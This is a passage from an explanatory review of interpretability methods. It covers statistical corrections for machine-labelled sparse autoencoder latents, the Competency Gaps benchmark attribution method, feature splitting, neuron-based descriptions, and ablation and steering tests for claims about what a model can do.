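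Guo and colleagues checked 100 latents from each assigned type, so each type's disagreement rate can be weighted by its share of the layer. GPT-4 classed 41% of layer 24 as semantic, and people agreed about 89% of those, or 36% of the layer. People also reassigned latents from the other four types, amounting to another 12% of the layer. The corrected semantic share is 36% if none of these became semantic and 48% if all did. With the matrix's higher disagreement rate, the range is 34% to 45%. Knowing which type people chose for each latent would give a single estimate.

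The estimated $r_{ij}$ apply only to the dictionary they came from. In a dictionary with fewer reasoning latents, a larger share of the latents labelled as reasoning would be mislabelled, even if the annotator were equally good at recognising reasoning latents.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A small human-labelled sample could also replace the machine's labels altogether, but the estimate would be less precise. With 400 random latents, an estimate of about 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that uses both kinds of label, correcting the estimate from the machine's labels by the average difference between human and machine labels on the items humans checked.

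Suppose people check 400 random latents and file 38 of them under reasoning, while the annotator files 50. The annotator reports 13% for the whole dictionary, so the estimate is 0.13 + (38 − 50)/400 = 0.10. In general, with $L$ checked latents and $U$ unchecked ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{checked}} (z_j - \lambda g_j)$$

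Here $z_j$ is the human label and $g_j$ is the machine label, each 1 for reasoning and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the machine labels count. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the machine labels are biased.

*PPI++* (2023) automatically sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In this example the best value is about 0.64, which lowers the standard error from 1.5 points to about 1.05. Without the machine labels, people would have to check roughly 800 latents to get the same precision. If the machine labels were useless, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the estimate would be about as precise as one based on the human checks alone. Reweighting is more precise still in this example, with a standard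 error of 0.9 points for the same 400 checks, because half of the checks go to the small category where most of the mistakes are.

PPI++ was also the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but it did not remove all the error. On the biology questions, it correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, when the true gap was 4.8. Its interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true value.

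According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the method is valid only if researchers produce the predictions independently of the data used for the correction. For a taxonomy, this means researchers should not tune the annotator's prompt on the latents that people later check. Otherwise the annotator will do better on those latents than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

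Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies a similar correction to each item, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. They could test, for example, whether reasoning latents become more common in later layers. Each latent gets an adjusted label:

$$\tilde z_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(z_i - g_i)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the latent and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the latent would be chosen for checking. An unchecked latent keeps its machine label. With 400 checks among 10,000 latents, $\pi_i$ is 0.04, so a checked latent that the machine wrongly labelled as reasoning gets 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. This value is meaningless as a label for one latent, but each checked latent represents 25 latents, and the average of all the adjusted labels is again 0.10.

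The method requires researchers to check a random sample of latents, each chosen with a known probability. If they check only the latents that look interesting or easy, the guarantee no longer holds. They also need to check a reasonable number. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with only 25 human labels, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks. That is good for so few labels, but below the usual 95%.

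Poor machine labels can also make the estimate less precise. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera gave the method human labels for 10% of the legislators' tweets. Adding the worst model's labels made the confidence interval 84% wider than using the human labels alone, and adding the best model's labels made it 20% wider. Combining three open models made the interval about as wide as with the human labels alone, so the machine labels still did not improve precision at that sample size. PPI++ tunes the weight given to the machine labels, which is meant to prevent such losses.

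All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they preserve any mistakes people make, for instance by reading only a latent's label. They also preserve errors caused by a poor definition of the category. In a simulation in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), an incomplete definition caused a bias that design-based supervised learning couldn't remove, even as the language model's error rate approached zero. If the definition of "reasoning" includes the word "therefore", a perfect annotator and a perfect correction will still count the invented latent as reasoning.

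Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find items with no clear answer, and reporting a range when there are some. In a simple version, if several models all put 8% of latents under reasoning and disagree about whether another 6% belong there, the share lies between 8% and 14%. The range would be too narrow if the models shared an error.

### How often does the conclusion change?

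Baumann and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure how annotation errors distort results. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They used these to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and many times with machine labels, varying the model and prompt.

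A conclusion counted as wrong if the machine labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels did, or showed a difference in the opposite direction. The average error rate, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference, was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Choosing conclusions at random would give an error rate of about 62%. Missed differences were the most common mistake. Error rates varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some attempts to classify ideology.

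These rates probably exaggerate the number of serious mistakes. The error rate approached 70% near the threshold for significance, where a tiny change in the labels can change whether a result is significant. Human labels from another sample of texts would also have changed some of those conclusions. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. But the study showed how easily someone could choose a convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

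Re-analyses of individual studies show larger changes. Yang and Wang had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The human grades gave an effect of 0.44, and the models' grades gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose grades correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate. In a study of Russian state television, the original labels showed that reports linked officials with good economic news more often than with bad, but labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite.

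When Yin and colleagues used their three models' scores to study the effects of AI on local labour markets, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on the model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who used models as recent as GPT-5.5, compared the incivility of Republican and Democratic legislators' tweets. Human labels showed slightly less incivility among Republicans, but labels from all ten set-ups of general-purpose models showed more, and the difference was significant for eight of them. On their other two datasets, the best models' estimates were close to the human ones.

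Design-based supervised learning brought every estimate for the tweets to within about 0.02 of the human result, including one from a model that had mislabelled 48% of them. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. For comparing category sizes between two models, a hundred carefully checked latents could therefore be safer evidence than thousands of uncorrected machine labels, provided the difference is large enough to detect in so small a sample.

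## Does a category of latents show what a model can do?

Even an accurate count of reasoning latents wouldn't show how well a model reasons, because a model can have latents that fire on proofs without being able to write proofs. Researchers also need a measure of performance. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses results from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Its method, Competency Gaps, divides a model's benchmark results among the latents that fire on the questions.

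### Dividing a test score among latents

The method runs each question through a model and averages each latent's activation over the question's tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. Let $s_{c,i}$ be this average for latent $c$ on question $i$, and let $m_i$ be the model's score on the question, from 0 to 1. The latent's performance score on a benchmark is

$$\chi_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

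A latent's score is the model's average score, with each question weighted by how strongly it activates the latent. Suppose three questions activate a latent at 2, 1 and 0, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. Its accuracy is 0.67, but the latent's score is (0 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0)/3, or 0.33, because the first answer counts twice as much as the second and the third doesn't count.

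A second formula measures how well a benchmark covers a latent. It divides the latent's total activation on the benchmark by the average total for all $K$ latents in the dictionary:

$$\chi_{\text{bench}} = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c',i}}$$

A latent with average coverage gets a score of 1. Bohacek and colleagues then average both scores over several benchmarks. If a latent never fires on a benchmark, they count that benchmark as zero in the coverage average and leave it out of the performance average. They call a latent "missing" if its combined coverage is practically zero, and a "model gap" if its combined performance is practically zero.

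They tried the method on five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing dictionaries and labels. The main suite has ten benchmarks of mathematics, logic, factual accuracy, social reasoning and bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, these were some of the latents at each extreme:

| | Examples of labels |
|---|---|
| Highest coverage | English Premier League football; the start of a new conversation |
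| Lowest coverage | Keeping professional boundaries in roleplay; references to the user's messages |
| Highest performance | Looping through sequences in code; the assistant promising to do its best |
| Lowest performance | Politely rejecting inappropriate requests; cooking times in recipes; the addition sign |

The ten benchmarks together missed 314 latents completely, and all but one of them individually missed at least 30% of the dictionary.

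The coverage results are easier to check, because anyone can read the benchmark questions. SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, had low coverage for latents about compilation and computer security, and none of its 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, few questions activated latents for Cuba and military conflict together, and a search confirmed that MMLU has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis. These are useful findings about the benchmarks, but they don't show what any model can do.

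The performance results are harder to interpret. In the ten main benchmarks, the activations come from the question text, and none of these benchmarks tests whether a model refuses requests. The low score for "politely rejecting inappropriate requests" therefore means that Llama often gave wrong answers to questions whose wording activated this latent, which doesn't show that it refuses badly. Bohacek and colleagues state that activation isn't capability and that only the benchmark's own scoring measures performance. They nevertheless interpret the low scores for refusals as part of a bias towards sycophancy, which the results on these questions don't support.

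### Inheriting the difficulty of the questions

A latent can also get a low score simply because it fires on hard questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of 50 easy questions correctly and 40% of 50 hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 65%. The invented "therefore" latent fires equally strongly on 10 of the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones, perhaps because hard questions contain longer arguments. If the model does no better or worse on questions with the word than on others of the same difficulty, the latent's score is

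$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + 40 \times 0.4}{50} = 0.50$$

This looks like a 15-point weakness, although the word "therefore" did not change any answer. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave the correction to future work. One remedy would be to compare questions of similar difficulty, as judged by other models' results.

This problem may explain one of their results. For a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the best latents included ones for LaTeX formulas and the word "Alternatively", which often introduces a new line of reasoning. The worst included ones for multi-digit numbers and boxed numerical answers. They take this to suggest that the model is good at the surface forms of mathematical reasoning but poor at its substance. But questions with large numbers may just be harder for any model of this size.

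Averaging over benchmarks can also distort a score, because every benchmark counts equally even if few of its questions activate the latent. Suppose a latent activates on one question in benchmark A, which the model gets wrong, and equally strongly on 200 questions in benchmark B, of which the model gets 160 right. The combined score is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.40, although the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly. For three of the five models, Bohacek and colleagues listed only latents that activated in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 questions, which makes such cases less likely.

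### How well do the gaps hold up?

The performance scores changed little when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, dropping a random fifth of the questions each time (standard deviation 0.014). The main themes also looked similar when they analysed Llama's results with a dictionary made for Gemma 2 2B. Neither check controls for question difficulty, since hard questions stay hard whichever dictionary is used.

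In another check, they removed the questions most closely tied to the best-performing latents, and the median performance score fell by 0.6%. Removing those tied to the worst-performing latents raised it by 1.3%. These changes are largely arithmetic, because removing questions that the model mostly got right tends to lower its average whatever the latents mean.

Competency Gaps also compares its gaps with those found by AutoDetect, an earlier tool in which language models write and grade test questions in 116 categories. AutoDetect had found Llama weak in 43 categories, and Competency Gaps flagged 42 of those along with all 73 of the others. This overlap is weak evidence for the method, because flagging every category without looking at the model would have recovered all 43. The comparison with garak, a toolkit for finding vulnerabilities, has the same weakness. Competency Gaps found every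 gap that garak did, but it flagged nine of the 11 categories for Llama and all 11 for Gemma.

The most direct test concerned a latent labelled "Foreign languages, names", which had a low score for Qwen3-4B. The researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. Qwen answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them. This is the right kind of experiment because it changes the suspected cause and keeps the rest of the question the same, but it is tiny. If the names made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 7% of the time, and one problem can't represent logic problems in general. The researchers also didn't test names such as Tom and James, so any names might have made the problem harder.

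### Why counting latents misleads

Many taxonomies report only how many latents fall into each category, without using test scores. That number depends heavily on how the dictionary divides concepts among latents, so a bigger category doesn't necessarily mean a stronger ability.

As dictionaries grow, one latent for a broad property often splits into several narrower ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example from dictionaries for an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They looked for latents that respond to strings beginning with "a". The table shows the share of strings with each two-letter beginning that activated each latent:

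| Dictionary size | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 108 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1457 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | 1794 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | 413 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | 183 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

The smaller dictionary has one latent for the letter, and the larger one has at least four. The embedding model is the same in both cases, so the extra latents don't mean it is better at spelling. The table also shows absorption, a problem that one of SAEBench's tests detects. Latent 1457 looks like a general latent for "a", but it doesn't fire on most strings beginning with "ab" because a more specific latent fires on them instead. Switching off latent 1457 to find out what the model uses it for would leave the three specific latents working.

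Grammar provides a similar example in a language model. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that identify nouns, verbs and the other parts of speech in Llama 3 8B. They trained a simple classifier for each of 17 categories and ranked the latents by how much they helped it. They then took latents from the top of each ranking until at least one of them fired on 95% of the category's words.

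No category corresponded to a single latent. The 17 groups contained 498 different latents, and 12% of them belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 was about 89% accurate on new text, roughly the same as one that used the whole dictionary. When the researchers replaced them with random latents, accuracy fell to 23%. The groups therefore contain information about grammar, but each one also fires on many words outside its category. In simple test sentences, the groups detected 94% of the parts of speech they should have, but only 19% of their detections were correct.

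Nouns and verbs needed larger groups of latents than categories such as determiners ("the", "a"). Bondielli and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a few latents that each detect one word can cover a category with only a few words. A large group may simply reflect a large vocabulary. The same could be true of a taxonomy with 500 latents for chemistry and 50 for logic, since chemistry has far more technical terms.

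Dense latents, which fire on a large share of all text, cause a different problem. If a latent fires equally strongly on every question, $s_{c,i}$ is constant and cancels out of the performance formula, leaving the model's ordinary accuracy. A latent labelled "legal argument" could then get a score that has nothing to do with law. Dense latents also get high coverage on every benchmark. Every question has a beginning, which may be why latents for the start of a conversation or document rank high in the coverage results for both Llama and Gemma.

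A dictionary also has no latents for things the model doesn't represent at all, and these may be the model's most serious weaknesses. A model that had learned no chemistry would have no chemistry latents, so Competency Gaps couldn't report a gap in chemistry. The wrong answers would instead lower the scores of whatever latents fired on the chemistry questions, such as those for numbers or capital letters.

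### Latents that do one thing and labels that describe another

Test results can reveal mistakes in the labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline is clickbait. For each dataset, they found the latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary that best separated the two answers, and had GPT-4o label it from the texts that activate it. In some cases, the label had little to do with the task:

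| Task | AUC | GPT-4o's label, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Is it connected with Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Is it connected with the United Kingdom? | 0.978 | Professional roles, locations and organisations |
| Is the headline clickbait? | 0.967 | Events, activities or items in particular places |
| Did an AI write the text? | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data |
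| Is the headline from Obama's presidency? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |

The latent that picks out Italian things is almost certainly mislabelled, because a latent for scientific authors could hardly do that so well. The latent that separates AI-written from human text fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so it is wrong to label it as being about either statistics or AI-written text. It separates the two because the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Its AUC therefore doesn't show that Gemma can recognise AI writing. Kantamneni and colleagues chose these cases because they were interesting, so the cases don't show how common such labels are.

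A label that is accurate in one language may also fail in another. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French versions of the test, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its label mentions living rooms and parlours but not English. Gemma may well understand the French phrase through other latents, so this failure doesn't show a gap in the model's knowledge.

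The study mainly tested whether latents help to train probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activation vectors. Using latents gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even when there was little training data or many of its labels were wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether a model represents a particular property can therefore usually find out without a sparse autoencoder.

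### Where latents work well

Latents are more convincing as a tool for exploring texts when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Jiang and colleagues use them this way, running a collection of documents through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recording which latents fire on each document. The documents can come from anywhere, including other models, so the results describe the documents and not the reader's abilities.

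One way to compare two collections is to calculate how often each latent fires in each one and look at the largest differences. Tests of this method used film descriptions of known genres and answers written in known tones. GPT-5 scored how closely the top five latents matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same property, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones.

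Next, they compared the answers of leading chat models. Some stored labels were poor, so they relabelled the top 200 latents. One language model then turned these into hypotheses, and another checked each hypothesis against every answer. They found, for example, that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models did. When they asked a language model to find the differences directly, it found smaller ones on average and used two to eight times as much compute.

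The latents also did better at finding unexpected combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten unusual texts, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and recovered the planted combinations by looking for latents that fired together surprisingly often. A language model given the same texts found some of the combinations on some attempts and missed them on others, depending on the order of the texts.

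The finding about Grok-4's behaviour is well supported, but that support comes from checking Grok-4's actual answers. The latents only suggested what to check. The finding also concerns what Grok-4 tends to do, which is different from how well it can do it.

There is some encouraging theory about the latents themselves. Peng and colleagues assume that a model builds each vector from a few "atomic" features out of a very large stock. They prove that under certain conditions a dictionary recovers the most common of these features first, and more of them as it grows. If $p_i$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is present, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers it whenever

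$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit into the dictionary. Suppose the frequencies are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, halving each time, and $C$ is 4. With three latents, the sum is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only the first feature. With five latents, the sum is 0.025, and it guarantees the first three.

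To test this, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their latents. The splitting described above was also partly reversible. Latents for the letter "a" got worse as the dictionaries grew, then improved again in the largest ones. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents per text as the largest. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few latents to be active.

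These results make it more reasonable to treat common latents as real features of a model rather than accidents of training. However, they come from models that produce one vector per text, and may not carry over to the token-level dictionaries that most taxonomies use. The theorem's guarantee is weakest for rare features, which could include many of those that matter for safety. It also doesn't make counts of latents reliable. The largest dictionary for Google's embedding model has separate latents for food, potatoes and hash browns, so one mention of hash browns can activate three latents in the same category.

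### Describing units by what they contribute

Part of the difficulty is that most labels describe what makes a unit fire. Labels that describe what the unit adds to the model's output, like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, are closer to claims about what the model does. In November 2026, two groups applied this approach to neurons, which researchers had largely abandoned in favour of latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

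An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret neurons through these vectors. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an existing automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

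In the cases the study sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A list of neurons about a subject can therefore be accurate even if no single one of them is necessary for answering questions about it.

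Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. They traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or a clearly dominant one. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

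With these descriptions, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the task much easier than it would be with similar passages on which the neuron doesn't fire. In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off, replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, and found that this repaired 73% of the damage that could have been repaired. A description with the right general theme but the wrong details would probably do badly on this test, so it would be a good one to adapt for latents.

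*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that neurons in an influential image model looked incoherent largely because of flaws in the model's design. He calls this a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues are more cautious and accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. If neurons turn out to be readable, a taxonomy could use the model's own units, and splitting between dictionaries of different sizes would no longer matter. But knowing that a neuron adds "John" still wouldn't show how often the model gives the right answer.

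### Tests for a capability claim

Suppose a taxonomy contains 200 reasoning latents, and someone claims that these give the model its ability to solve mathematical problems. Ablation, or switching the latents off, is the obvious place to start. The result needs two comparisons, one with other latents that are equally active and one with an unrelated task. Invented results might look like this:

| Latents switched off | Mathematics problems solved | History questions answered |
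|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% |
| 200 reasoning latents | 40% | 69% |
| 200 other latents, equally active | 57% | 69% |

Switching off the reasoning latents lowered the model's mathematics score by 20 points, and switching off the others lowered it by 3, so about 17 points of the loss are specific to the category. If the history score had also dropped by 20 points, the latents would probably be doing something more general, such as keeping the text grammatical. It's best to grade only the final answers, because switching off a latent for "therefore" could otherwise lower the score just by making the solutions read oddly. A small loss would be harder to interpret, because other latents may compensate for the ones switched off.

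In the opposite test, steering, researchers force latents on to see whether the model gets better at the task. Similar labels don't guarantee similar effects. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five units with similar-looking descriptions, and in each group only one unit had a steering effect on a given prompt. One group, for a question about the colour of a sapphire, had three units that all seemed to be about blue. A category of such units could contain many that contribute nothing to the answer.

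Steering must produce more correct answers, not just text that sounds more like mathematics, to support a claim about ability. The reasoning categories of Venhoff and colleagues come closest to this standard, since steering with them greatly improved some base models' scores. Neurons may also be useful here. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen for what they contribute steered models about as well as trained methods did.

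Their second study also shows why a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. They examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A poor benchmark score would have suggested that these models were safe, but evidence from the neurons helped to show otherwise.

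The last test is whether a category's latents help predict which new problems the model will solve, as they should if the category reflects an ability. Researchers could fit a simple predictor on one set of problems, using the latents' activations and an estimate of each problem's difficulty, then try it on another set and compare it with a predictor that uses difficulty alone. Suppose difficulty alone predicts 72% of the results correctly and adding the reasoning latents raises this to 78%. The category is then informative, unless adding 200 random latents also raises accuracy to 78%, in which case the improvement isn't specific to the category.

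Competency Gaps already collects most of the data for such a test, because it records the activations and the result for every question. Bohacek and colleagues dropped a fifth of the questions at random, which shows that the scores are stable but not that they predict anything. Calculating the scores on nine benchmarks and using them to predict the results on the tenth would be more informative, because a latent whose score only reflected the difficulty of the earlier questions would help much less on new ones.
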